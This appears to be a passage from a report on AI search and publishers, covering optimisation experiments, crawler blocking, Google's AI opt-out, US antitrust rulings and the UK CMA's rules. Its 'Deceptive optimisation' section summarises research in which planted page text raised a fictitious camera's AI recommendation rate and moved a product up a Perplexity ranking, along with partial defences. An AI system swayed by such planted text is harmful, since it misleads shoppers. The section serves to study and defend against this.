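Sites may feel they have to edit anyway. In the experiment by Sourirajan and colleagues, unedited pages became less visible as their rivals edited theirs. When all four rivals had edited their pages, a page with a single edit was less visible than an unedited page was when nobody had edited. Averaged over all levels of competition, though, most edited pages did better than unedited ones.

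This resembles the prisoner's dilemma between publishers described earlier. Suppose the expense of editing is equivalent to losing one percentage point of visibility. If one site edits and gains three points, its net gain is two points. If all five edit, they still average 20% visibility, but each has paid for the editing. The companies that sell the edits would then benefit most.

### An edit can make a page harder to find

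In most of these experiments, the model receives a fixed set of pages. For *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead built a complete search system with 171,003 web pages. They ran each query, picked a page that had reached the language model, had it rewritten, put it back in the index and ran the query again.

Rewriting a page's main text often made the page less likely to be found and cited. According to Martinez, edited pages appeared about 9% less often in the top 20 results and 16% less often in the top ten after a second round of ranking. They received about 6% fewer citations. A rewrite can remove the words that a search system matches to the query, even if the language model would be more likely to cite the new version if it received it.

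In an invented example, an edit makes the gardening site's page 20% more likely to be cited if the model reads it, but 30% less likely to reach the model. The page's overall chance of being cited falls by 16% (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84).

The experiment probably exaggerates this danger. It tested edits only on pages that had already reached the model, so an edit could push a page out of the results but couldn't bring one in. A page that already ranks poorly has less visibility to lose. The first stage of the search also relied on matching words, while some commercial services rely more on meaning.

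*What Drives AI Citations?* examines that step in a real service. It tested a small OpenAI model with 651 questions about American home internet, using the company's developer interface, which shows the model's searches and the pages they found. The model consulted about 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own list, but 3.5% of those between 11th and 20th place.

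Part of that advantage comes from the order itself. In a separate experiment, the model received the same eight sources in different orders. It cited a source 60% of the time when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini showed no such preference.

A publisher can't simply aim for the top of ChatGPT's list, because ChatGPT runs different searches each time. Two runs of the same question on the same day produced almost entirely different searches, and only 15% of the cited pages appeared in both. Ranking well on Google was also little help, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT found were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches. AI Overviews overlap much more with Google's ordinary results, so a high Google ranking is probably more useful there.

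### Shopping queries and coverage on other sites

Edits have looked most promising in shopping. *E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 detailed product requests with Amazon listings and tested 15 hand-written editing strategies on five AI systems. Martinez reports that ten of the strategies had no effect or did harm. Automatically improved instructions worked better, and the strategy they produced also worked on other products and systems.

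Sourirajan and colleagues found large gains on a separate set of shopping queries. Concise writing raised visibility by 31% and quotations by only 8%, while their full system more than doubled it. Such edits could plausibly work for product listings, because the AI search system has to choose between similar items and a clearer description can affect which one it picks. However, the tests measured only position or visibility, so they don't show whether sales increased.

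For little-known companies, other people's pages may matter more than their own. *What Drives AI Citations?* also studied small vendors of business software. The odds that ChatGPT's answer named a vendor were about 40 times as high when a cited third-party page named it, compared with about four times as high for large internet providers. The models already know the large providers and often name them without a supporting page.

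However, ChatGPT can recognise a product and still rarely recommend it. In Sharma's study of 112 startups, which Martinez summarises, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general requests for products of their kind.

A brand's name also affects the recommendation. In the internet-provider study, ChatGPT's model received identical product descriptions under different brand names and was told that the names were random. The same description reached the top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. Editing a company's own page would not remove that difference.

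A new mower company could reasonably seek a review on an independent gardening site. But the evidence that third-party coverage leads AI search to recommend a product is observational, and products that attract reviews may already be better or better known. A convincing test would arrange coverage for a random half of similar products and compare how often AI search recommended each half.

### FAQ sections and structured data

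Advice on generative engine optimisation often includes adding FAQ sections, summary boxes, author details and structured data to pages. Structured data is markup that labels information on a page, such as a product's price or an article's author, so that software can identify it. Most of it uses a shared vocabulary called schema.org.

All of these features appear to work if one simply compares pages that have them with pages that don't. *What Drives AI Citations?* also compared pages within the same website, across ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity:

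| Feature | Citations, comparing different sites | Citations, comparing pages on the same site |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ section | 18.1% more | 3.4% fewer |
| Summary box | 20.9% more | 6.9% more |
| Author details | 14.9% more | 4.6% fewer |
| schema.org markup | 7.5% more | 5.3% fewer |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The first comparison is misleading because frequently cited sites are more likely to use these features. FAQ sections appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of sites and 23% of those from the least-cited quarter. A site with a large staff might add FAQs but be cited more often because its pages are better.

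Earlier research had the same weakness. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that a 2025 study of 1,100 pages found recent dates and well-structured HTML to be the strongest predictors of citation but did not separate their effects from those of the website.

Structured data may still be useful. In the search system built by Kim and colleagues, optimising titles, descriptions, headings and markup partly offset the damage from rewriting the main text. But they designed it to index each of those elements separately, so it is unclear how much the result applies to Google or ChatGPT. Structured data may also serve other purposes, such as displaying a recipe's cooking time in ordinary results.

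Within a site, pages that matched people's questions more closely did get more citations. Pages whose best paragraph matched a question one standard deviation better, roughly the difference between an average page and one better than 84% of the others, had 15.5% more citations. For titles, the same difference in match went with 14.1% more citations, although there was no such benefit for ChatGPT taken separately. The gardening site might therefore benefit from titling its page "How to remove dandelions without chemicals" and answering that question directly in a paragraph. This is still an association, since a page with a clearer title may be better in other ways.

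### Google's advice and llms.txt

Google recommends few special techniques beyond the indexing and snippet requirements described earlier. Google has an interest in discouraging tricks that affect its results, but the experiments broadly support its advice, because the system can't cite a page it doesn't retrieve. But the advice covers only Google's services.

Some consultants and website tools have promoted llms.txt, a proposed text file in which a site describes itself and lists its most useful pages for language models. Unlike robots.txt, it doesn't tell crawlers what they may fetch. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* that, according to Google's documentation, Search ignores the file for visibility and ranking. Five of the paper's eight authors work for Google.

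Other evidence they collect suggests that hardly any service reads the file:

- Ahrefs found the file on about 38,000 of the 137,210 websites it examined. In May 2026, 97% of those sites had no recorded request for it.
- Borysenko tested 15 AI tools three times each on a website. None requested the file.
- SE Ranking, a search marketing company, compared nearly 300,000 websites. About 10% had the file, and it found no sign that they received more citations.

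None of these was a randomised experiment on citations, but a file that nobody fetches can't have much effect. Chrome's Lighthouse tool, which checks websites for problems, includes an optional test for llms.txt. The test reports server errors when fetching the file and marks a missing file as "not applicable", so it doesn't show that Google's AI systems use llms.txt.

A summary like the one in the file may be more useful on the page itself. Puerto and colleagues put a similar summary at the top of pages that the model was certain to read. Among retail products, 26% moved up the list of citations, 13% moved down and the rest stayed put. The summary also helped with video games but had no significant effect on answers to questions. A shop could try putting a short, accurate summary at the top of its product pages, where shoppers can read it too.

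### One attempt to measure visits

Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, counted actual visits from ChatGPT to Glasp, their own company's website. In January 2026, the company changed hundreds of thousands of pages that answer questions about YouTube videos. It rewrote titles as questions and put short answers at the top. It also merged duplicate addresses and created pages at nonexistent addresses that AI crawlers had requested. The rest of the site stayed the same and served as a comparison group.

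The result looks very different depending on the comparison:

| Measure of growth in ChatGPT visits | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Whole site, lowest day in January to highest day in May | 38.2 |
| Edited pages, January to May | 6.1 |
| Unedited pages, January to May | 3.5 |
| Estimated immediate effect of the changes | 1.82 |

Visits to the edited pages rose 38-fold, but visits to the unedited pages also more than tripled, mainly because more people were using ChatGPT. A company selling this service could accurately report the 38-fold rise without mentioning this general growth. Watanabe and Nakayashiki suspect that many published success stories leave it out.

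Even the estimate of 1.82 is uncertain. The edited pages had been gaining on the others by about 11% a month before the changes, and four more months at that rate would have put them about 50% ahead by May. The 1.82 is an estimate of the jump in January beyond that trend. When the researchers looked for jumps at other dates, when nothing had changed, they found some nearly as large. By that test, a jump of this size could appear by chance about 16% of the time.

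The changes may well have worked, but the study doesn't show which ones did. Some of the extra visits probably went to the new pages, so rewriting an existing page could have a much smaller effect. Google clicks to the edited pages fell by about 25%, compared with 20% for the whole site, which suggests the edits did little harm in ordinary search. But the company had chosen not to rewrite pages that got many Google clicks, so this doesn't show that rewriting a successful page is safe.

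Martinez found very few other attempts to measure traffic. In one, a company used AI to optimise pages on a large scale and reported 20% more traffic than a control group, but it gave too little information about the groups to support a general estimate. The survey found no technique with a stable effect on visits across several services.

A publisher with many similar pages could run a better test fairly cheaply. The gardening site, for example, could rewrite a random half of its pages on weeds and compare visits to the two halves over several months. Google's new figures on clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode make this easier than it was when Glasp made its changes. An agency that claims its edits work should be willing to run the same test.

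### Deceptive optimisation

Deceptive optimisation tries to influence an AI answer with false evidence or with text meant to steer the model instead of informing readers. Martinez proposes that legitimate edits must keep the facts true, use real evidence, contain no hidden commands and disclose commercial interests. Under these conditions, a publisher could add a genuine test result to a lawnmower review, but not an invented customer review.

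Planted text can have a large effect on AI product recommendations. Nestaas and colleagues, whose work Martinez summarises, used it to raise the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Pfrommer and colleagues moved a product up about three places in a Perplexity model's ranking. That test doesn't show that a manipulated page would be found in an ordinary search, because the researchers told the system which pages to read. AI companies have also changed their products since these experiments.

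Some defences work at least partly. One research system, which compares documents with each other before passing them to the model, reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80%. *E-GEO* found that a short instruction to flag questionable content put openly manipulative text at a disadvantage. With that instruction in place, its automatic editing system tended to produce ordinary, non-manipulative prose.

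These results come from research systems, so they don't show how well Google or OpenAI protect their own services. Strict filters may also hurt honest publishers by mistaking a small company's legitimate promotion of its products for manipulation. Martinez therefore recommends that developers measure how often their defences reject legitimate pages as well as how many attacks they stop.

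## Tests of opting out and blocking crawlers

In autumn 2026, a small website withdrew from Google's AI features for four weeks and lost an estimated 23% of its clicks from Google. Large news sites that blocked AI companies' crawlers in 2023 lost an estimated 7% of their visits in the following weeks, but blocking may not have been the cause. Neither result shows what would happen if most publishers withdrew together.

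### What each control stops

Publishers can keep their text out of AI products in several ways, but no single control covers everything.

| Control | What it stops | What it doesn't affect |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule for GPTBot | OpenAI's future crawling for training | ChatGPT's search answers, if OAI-SearchBot still has access |
| robots.txt rule for OAI-SearchBot | Use of the site in ChatGPT's search answers | Google, and possibly pages that ChatGPT fetches at a user's request |
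| robots.txt rule for Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Google's developer tools | AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary results |
| Snippet limits | Some or all of a page's text in ordinary snippets, AI Overviews and AI Mode | The ordinary link |
| Network-level blocking | Requests from crawlers that the network recognises | Copies already made, and crawlers in disguise |
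| Google's opt-out control | Links to the site in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and grounding for both | Ordinary results and training |

Google-Extended is a robots.txt rule with no crawler of its own. Google's usual crawlers still fetch the page, and Google checks the rule to decide how it may use the copy. Adding the rule does not keep a site out of AI Overviews.

Snippet limits do affect AI Overviews. A tag called nosnippet removes all of a page's text from Google's results, max-snippet sets a maximum length, and data-nosnippet removes only a marked passage. The gardening site could mark its own method for removing dandelions and leave the rest of the page available. But the marked text also disappears from ordinary results, which may make people less likely to click.

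The opt-out control, a switch in Search Console, avoids that drawback. Google introduced it for some British sites on 3 June 2026 under an order from the CMA, and for sites worldwide on 31 August. The control also covers AI Overviews in Discover. Google says it won't use the setting to rank ordinary results. According to PPC Land, a senior Google executive called building the control a "huge engineering project", because Google had to keep pages out of AI answers while ranking them normally elsewhere.

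### How many sites block crawlers, and which crawlers obey

News sites commonly block AI crawlers, but retailers rarely do. Fletcher (2024), cited in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), found that 48% of widely used news websites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. In Zhao and Berman's data, about 75% of 30 large news sites blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. The share was below 60% among the top 500 news sites and below 10% among the top retailers. Retailers have less reason to block, because they want people to find their products and don't make their money from the product descriptions.

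Restrictions also spread quickly through the web text that AI companies use for training. According to *terms.txt* (2026), rules against AI crawlers covered almost none of this text in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of it, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often block by name and most often explicitly allow. These counts don't show how many sites use Google's newer opt-out control.

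Evidence is mixed on whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found that major crawlers generally do, and another that found only moderate compliance. Part of the difference comes from spoofing, where a program gives a false name. If someone else's program uses the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and ignores robots.txt, a site's logs will seem to show OpenAI ignoring it. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses its crawlers use, so site owners can check whether a visit came from OpenAI.

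Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built SAGEO Arena, tested various robots.txt rules on working websites. According to Zhao and Berman's summary, crawlers complied less with stricter rules, and some types, including AI crawlers, rarely checked the file. Network-level blocking is stronger because the server, or a company such as Cloudflare, refuses the request, but it still fails against a crawler that passes for an ordinary browser.

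*Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) points out that such studies measure whether crawlers fetch pages or have permission to, not what happens as a result of a fetch. Publishers also need to know whether blocking crawlers changes how many people visit their sites.

### News sites that blocked AI crawlers

Zhao and Berman examined how blocking AI crawlers affected visits to 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the New York Times. Of these, 24 blocked at least one AI crawler, most of them in the second half of 2023. Zhao and Berman used difference-in-differences to compare weekly visits to these 24 sites with visits to sites that had not yet blocked a crawler or never did. They followed each site from 12 weeks before blocking to six weeks after.

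The revised version of the paper, from April 2026, gives these estimates:

| Source of traffic data | Estimated change in visits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | down 7.1% | down 13.2% to down 0.7% |
| Semrush | down 6.7% | down 13.5% to up 0.7% |
| Comscore | down 6.3% | down 13.9% to up 2.1% |

Comscore records desktop browsing by a panel of American households, so a drop in crawler visits can't explain Comscore's figure. The three estimates are close, but they cover the same sites in the same weeks, so they are not independent evidence. Another statistical method gives a fall of only 1.8% in the Comscore data.

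The first version of the paper reported much larger falls, of 23% in total visits and 14% in household visits. The main analysis now stops before May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews. This makes the newer figures more credible, because after that date overviews and ranking changes could have affected publishers that blocked crawlers differently from those that didn't.

Zhao and Berman also tested several other explanations. Publishers were no more likely to block after a drop in traffic, and 19 of the 24 made no other changes to their robots.txt files at the time. None of the other five changed the rules for search engines. When the researchers assigned blocking dates at random, they found no systematic decline.

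However, blocking seems unlikely to have caused such a large loss so quickly. The average site in the sample had about 5.65 million visits a day, so a 7% fall would be about 400,000 visits a day. According to Similarweb, ChatGPT referred fewer than one million visits to news publishers in the first five months of 2024, which is less than the average site would have lost in three days.

Zhao and Berman therefore suggest that the main cause was lost brand exposure. If a chatbot mentions a newspaper less often, fewer people may think of going to its website. But blocking GPTBot affects only what OpenAI collects afterward, so a model that has already learned about a newspaper can still mention it, and chatbots rarely searched the web in 2023. If lost exposure were the main cause, the loss would probably also grow as companies trained new models, but the estimates stay negative and are no longer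 statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

The start of the American football season in September may have distorted the comparison, because the sample includes ESPN, CBS Sports, Fox Sports and other sports sites. If the sites that had not yet blocked crawlers relied more on football, their traffic would have risen and the blockers would have seemed to lose readers. Testing with random dates wouldn't reveal this problem, because those dates wouldn't line up with the season. Only six of the 30 sites never blocked crawlers, so a few unusual ones could also strongly affect the comparison.

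Smaller publishers have less reason to worry about these results. Among news sites ranked 101st to 500th, visits rose by an estimated 1.7% after blocking crawlers, with a margin of error ranging from a 9% fall to a 14% rise. The study provides little evidence about opting out of Google's AI features, which didn't exist in their present form during the period it covers.

### One site's test of Google's opt-out

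*We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) reports a test of the opt-out control by Cyrus Shepard's search marketing newsletter. The newsletter opted its site out of Google's AI features for 28 days, then opted back in.

The site disappeared from AI answers within an hour of opting out. Its AI impressions fell from 500 to 1,000 a day to zero. They returned almost as quickly when it opted back in. In one example search, the site still ranked first in the ordinary results when it no longer appeared in the AI overview.

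Google didn't yet report clicks from AI features separately, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks when it appeared in those features with its total when it didn't. He got 0.9 clicks per 100 AI impressions, with a range of 0.7 to 1.1. The site's overall click-through rate was about 0.4%, so AI features supplied 21% of its clicks from about 10% of its impressions. Shepard adds another 2% for a "halo effect", because people seemed slightly more likely to click the site's ordinary link when the overview also cited it.

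These percentages come from very few clicks. If 500 to 1,000 AI impressions were 10% of the total, the site's links appeared 5,000 to 10,000 times a day and brought 20 to 40 clicks. At the midpoint, AI features would have supplied about seven of 30 clicks a day, or 190 of 840 over four weeks. If Shepard compared two periods of equal length, the true number could, by chance, be from about 110 to 270, or 13% to 32% of all clicks. The halo effect is about 15 clicks in four weeks, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation in the site's total.

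A popular new article or a shift in rankings during those 28 days could also have changed total clicks, and there was no second site for comparison. Opting back in helps somewhat, since a steady rise or fall in traffic wouldn't normally reverse when someone changes a setting. Several switches on randomly chosen dates would have been more convincing.

Shepard had also worked on getting the site cited and warns against applying the result to other sites. The test shows that the control works as described, and that a site Google cites often can lose a meaningful number of visits just by opting out. It is a poor guide to how many visits a newspaper or the gardening site would lose.

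### Why publishers have been waiting

Large publishers don't seem to have published comparable tests. In *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product review site Trusted Reviews, said, "Everyone is holding off." The Economist Group hadn't tested the opt-out either.

The main reason was a lack of data. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) described a report that broke down AI impressions by page, country, device and date, but left out clicks. As Southern (2026) noted in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*, site owners had to decide without the figures they most needed. Google had to give British publishers click data by 3 December. Dicker expected it shortly before Black Friday, when a site that earns money from shopping recommendations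 would be especially reluctant to experiment.

Publishers also object that the current control covers several AI features at once, so they must leave all of them or none. A newspaper might want to appear in AI Overviews but not in AI Mode. It might also be losing readers to summaries in Discover while getting useful visits from Search.

Google now puts Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside some AI Overviews. Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, reported in July that this made opting out riskier for news publishers, but Google hasn't confirmed whether sites that opt out lose those places. A headline in Top Stories could be worth far more to a newspaper than a citation under a summary.

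David Buttle, who runs a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send just enough visits to keep publishers in its AI features voluntarily. Google introduced more prominent links in October, which fits that explanation but would also make sense if Google wanted to improve the feature for searchers.

Controls for individual pages are due by 3 March 2027. They would allow a much better test, because the gardening site could opt out a random half of its topics and compare them with the rest. It should choose whole topics instead of single pages, because if it withdrew one dandelion page and Google cited its other dandelion page instead, the test would make opting out seem less harmful than it is.

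### What the click data show

Google released the click data worldwide on 1 December 2026, two days before the deadline. According to Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, the report groups queries into topics because Google says listing them individually would risk people's privacy.

Google said that half of the sites with daily AI impressions have a higher click-through rate from AI features than from Search overall. The first outside checks were less encouraging:

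| Source | Sites | Click-through rate from AI features |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | About ten | 0.15% combined, from 0.09% to 4.74% for individual sites |
| Southern | Ten | Combined rate less than half that of web search |
| Wilson-Beales | Several, mostly publishers | Usually below the site's overall rate |

The figures in the first row come from *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) and cover 165 million AI impressions and about 250,000 clicks. One site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. Without it, the combined click-through rate rises from 0.15% to about 0.66%. Schwartz's own site, Search Engine Roundtable, had a click-through rate of 0.7% from AI features and 0.4% overall, close to Shepard's estimates for a similar kind of site.

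*Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) also combines the clicks from all ten sites, which gives large sites more weight. Google's claim counts every site once, so a blog with 20 AI impressions a day has the same weight as a national newspaper. Half of all sites could therefore do better in AI features even if most impressions go to sites that do worse. The journalists' samples are also small and not random.

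A high click-through rate from AI features doesn't show that a site has gained visitors. Suppose the gardening site's ordinary links appeared 10,000 times a month before AI overviews and brought 100 clicks. With overviews, those links still appear 10,000 times but bring only 60 clicks, and 1,000 impressions in AI features bring eight more. The click-through rate from AI features is 0.8%, higher than the overall rate of 0.62%, but the site has lost 32 clicks a month.

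More AI impressions don't necessarily bring more readers. Wilson-Beales (2026) compared two periods in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* and found that AI impressions in Search rose on every site while click-through rates fell on most. In Discover, AI features supplied a large share of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller share of their clicks. Discover's summaries may satisfy readers, or Google may show them with stories that few people would have opened anyway.

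A publisher can now add up the clicks it gets from AI features before deciding whether to opt out. Wilson-Beales calls these clicks "exposed" rather than lost, because some of those readers would use an ordinary link instead. If 80 of the gardening site's 1,000 monthly clicks come from AI features and 20 of those readers would click its ordinary result, opting out would by itself reduce its traffic by about 60 clicks, or 6%. The report doesn't show how many readers would switch, so a publisher still has to run a test.

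The exposed clicks may also include some from Top Stories. Google doesn't specify in its help pages whether the report counts clicks on those headlines when they appear inside an overview. If it does, a newspaper could overestimate the value of its citations by including clicks on its headlines.

The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) argues that subscription publishers have the strongest case for opting out and that sites funded by advertising usually don't have a good one. This is plausible, because a subscription site loses less income when a casual reader doesn't visit. But some of a newspaper's casual readers may later subscribe, and the new report doesn't show which visitors do.

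### Why one site's result doesn't predict a joint opt-out

When Shepard's site opted out of Google's AI features, the overview in the example search still appeared and cited other sites. Search Engine Land says that opting out generally changes which sites can appear in an AI answer, but people still see an answer. A test on one site therefore measures the effect of losing its own citations, not how many clicks would return if so many sites opted out that Google had no good answer to show.

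The second effect could be much larger. In the randomised experiment, hiding overviews altogether raised organic clicks on the affected searches by about 66%, based on the revised figures.

Adding up results from single sites would also be misleading. If the gardening site opts out and Google cites a rival instead, the rival gets some of the clicks the gardening site loses. Suppose 100 gardening sites tested the control at different times and each lost 6% of its clicks. If they all opted out at once, they couldn't all lose those clicks to one another. Some of the clicks might go to sites outside the group, and others might return to the ordinary results.

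Readers who switch sites would also distort the comparison between news sites that blocked crawlers and those that didn't. If blocking reduced visits to the first group by 4% and those readers raised visits to the second group by 3%, the measured gap would be about 7%, even though the true loss was 4%. That loss might disappear if every newspaper blocked the same crawlers, because readers could not switch to a rival that allowed them.

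## Court rulings and regulators' decisions

Google created its opt-out control largely because a British regulator pressed for it. In the United States, a federal judge refused in 2025 to order a similar control, and in 2026 dismissed three lawsuits by publishers. Neither the judge nor the regulator has made Google pay for the text it uses in AI answers.

### The opt-out an American judge refused

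Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search. The case concerned the deals that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, so publishers were not parties to it. Still, one remedy the government requested would have helped publishers by requiring Google to let them keep their content out of its AI products.

In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order an opt-out for publishers because no publisher had testified. The court therefore had no first-hand evidence of what publishers would withhold or what they would lose by staying in. Because the refusal rested on this lack of evidence, it doesn't establish that an opt-out would be unlawful or harmful.

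Mehta was also reluctant to intervene while AI was changing the market. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) quotes him as writing that chatbots "may yet prove to be game changers", which he saw as a reason to let competition develop.

### Why three lawsuits failed

Publishers also brought cases before Judge Mehta, the first in 2023. He dismissed a suit by two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, on 20 March 2026. On 30 September he dismissed suits by Chegg, an education technology company, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety.

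Chegg and Penske argued that Google uses its dominance in search to get content for AI without paying, because publishers that refuse risk losing their place in the results. They relied on antitrust law rather than copyright law. The Columbia Journalism Review called Penske's suit a new approach after two federal judges ruled for Anthropic and Meta in copyright cases in June 2025.

Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, explains how each of the main claims failed:

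| Claim | What the publisher had to show | Why Mehta rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing (Chegg and Penske) | Google agreed to supply visits in exchange for content | Publishers expected visits, but Google hadn't agreed to send any |
| Tying visits to the use of content for AI (Chegg and Penske) | Google supplied visits only on condition that it could use the content | Google doesn't promise any particular number of visits in return for content |
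| Tying AI Overviews to Search (Penske) | Search and AI Overviews are separate products | The complaint didn't plausibly show that they are |
| Tying visits to the supply of content (Helena) | Google made customers take a second product to get the first | Google was acquiring the content, not selling it |

The first claim was central, but it was legally weak because no contract backed the old exchange of pages for visits. If the gardening site gets 1,000 visits from Google in May and 600 in June, Google has broken no promise. Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" and that sending traffic to free content "is simply how a general search engine works", as quoted in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026).

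According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026), Mehta also found that the newspapers in the Helena case didn't take part in the market they said Google had restrained. They therefore lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. They had also sued too late.

Google had made a similar argument about Chegg. It pointed out that Chegg didn't claim to compete with it, and said that publishers choose whether to make their pages available, according to the summary of its motion in MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg’s US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025). Chegg replied that this choice isn't a real one. It argued that with more competition it could turn Google away and rely on other search engines, according to MLex's *Chegg urges US judge to reject Google's move to dismiss antitrust case* (2025).

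Chegg's description of the market is convincing, since Google handles 89.2% of American general searches, according to the figure Singh cites. But American antitrust law doesn't forbid a monopolist from insisting on tough terms. The publishers also had to show that Google's behaviour was a recognised type of unlawful conduct, and they failed.

### What the judge said about harm

Mehta said he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose work Google repurposes without paying, but that antitrust law can't substitute for legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). He didn't say whether Congress should act.

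The rulings leave open whether AI Overviews take visits from publishers, because at this stage of a case a judge asks whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would mean the defendant broke the law. Better evidence of lost traffic would not have changed the outcome of these suits, since a fall in visits doesn't show that Google had agreed to send them. Such evidence would matter at trial, especially for calculating damages.

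The September ruling was open to appeal. Singh also proposes a theory that none of the three suits tried. In this theory, Google acquires publishers' content for two uses, the search index and AI training and grounding, and as the dominant buyer it can insist on getting both. Economists call this kind of power monopsony. Because the theory starts from the fact that Google is the buyer, the main objection in the Helena case becomes part of the claim. Singh wants the government to bring the case, and a government agency wouldn't have to show that it had been injured itself.

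The theory has two weaknesses. First, Mehta has already treated Search and its AI features as one product, and might see indexing and grounding as one use. Second, Singh writes that any publisher in Google's index must permit the use of its content for AI, which was no longer fully true in October 2026 because Google had offered an opt-out control worldwide since 31 August. A new case would probably be stronger on what Google did before that date.

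### Copyright remains open

None of these rulings decides whether Google's use of publishers' text infringes copyright. Most of the decided cases concern AI training. In one, a federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing product. Abu-Fadel notes that the case did not involve Google.

American law forbids people to get around technical barriers that protect copyrighted work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein found Ziff Davis hadn't shown that robots.txt, a file that tells bots not to copy a site, is such a barrier. A crawler that ignores robots.txt might therefore not break that law, although the copying could still infringe copyright. A publisher that blocks crawlers at the network level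 would probably have a better argument, because the server refuses the request.

Unlike training cases, AI search cases also raise the question of how closely a summary may follow its source. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts. An overview can explain that dandelions regrow from their roots without infringing copyright, but one that tracks an article's structure and phrasing is riskier. In November 2025, a New York judge let publishers proceed with a claim of this kind against the AI company Cohere, without deciding whether Cohere had infringed.

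### Why the British regulator could act

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose proportionate rules on the company without having to show that it broke the law. The status requires substantial and entrenched market power, but the CMA says it doesn't imply that a company has acted anti-competitively.

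One of those powers lets the CMA stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its AI services alongside its search engine. The reasoning is close to the tying argument that failed in the United States. Google told the CMA, much as Mehta had concluded, that Search is an integrated product rather than a collection of separable features. The CMA still ordered Google to let publishers appear in search results without appearing in its AI services.

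### What the publisher rules require

The rules of 3 June 2026 cover grounding and training, in Search and in Google's other AI products, such as the Gemini assistant. The CMA added fine-tuning after publishers warned that Google could use it to get around a grounding opt-out. Google first objected that a control over fine-tuning could make its ranking worse, but later said it didn't expect to need a new control because Google-Extended could cover fine-tuning. So a publisher that wants to withhold its text from both grounding and training will apparently have to use two settings.

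The controls don't require Google to remove text that its models have already learned from. Google isn't allowed to pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages. Publishers objected that the legality of some of these datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that anyone can use them, so they give Google no special advantage.

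The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* also bans Google from downranking publishers for using the controls, or otherwise disadvantaging them, "in general search outside of search generative AI features". The ban might therefore not protect a newspaper that opted out and lost a Top Stories place inside an AI Overview.

The rules protect publishers in any country, but only for AI answers shown to people in the UK. The CMA included foreign publishers partly so that British sites that opted out wouldn't lose readers to foreign rivals that couldn't opt out. It also banned Google from retaliating in other countries against publishers that use the UK opt-out. An American site that opts out of US results seems to depend mainly on Google's assurances.

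Google must give publishers their impressions, clicks and click-through rates from AI features. It may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, although many publishers wanted them separately. Google said that people increasingly move between the two and that separate figures would be volatile.

The rules also require Google to provide information that identifies which visits came from an AI feature. This could be more useful than the click totals, because a newspaper could check in its own records whether those readers stay longer or subscribe more often. The CMA reasoned that publishers would trust their own measurements more than Google's.

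Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit sources clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach them. Many publishers asked for a minimum standard or for "prominent" links, but the CMA declined because it didn't want to dictate design. The rules set no minimum size, number or position for links. The CMA also dropped a draft reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, after Google said these were hard to identify and that it might have to show dozens of links.

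Most of these duties began on 3 December 2026, six months after the decision. Google has until 3 March 2027, nine months after the decision, to provide controls for individual pages. It had argued that page controls would require constant recrawling, but the CMA found no evidence of this.

In the first year, Google must report every six months on its compliance and on how many publishers use each control. Publishers wanted an independent audit at the start. The regulator considered that unnecessary but can order one later if it has concerns.

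### Why Google can keep using one crawler

Many publishers wanted the regulator to require Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The gardening site could then block the AI crawler in robots.txt, as it can with OpenAI's, and check its server logs to see whether Google had obeyed.

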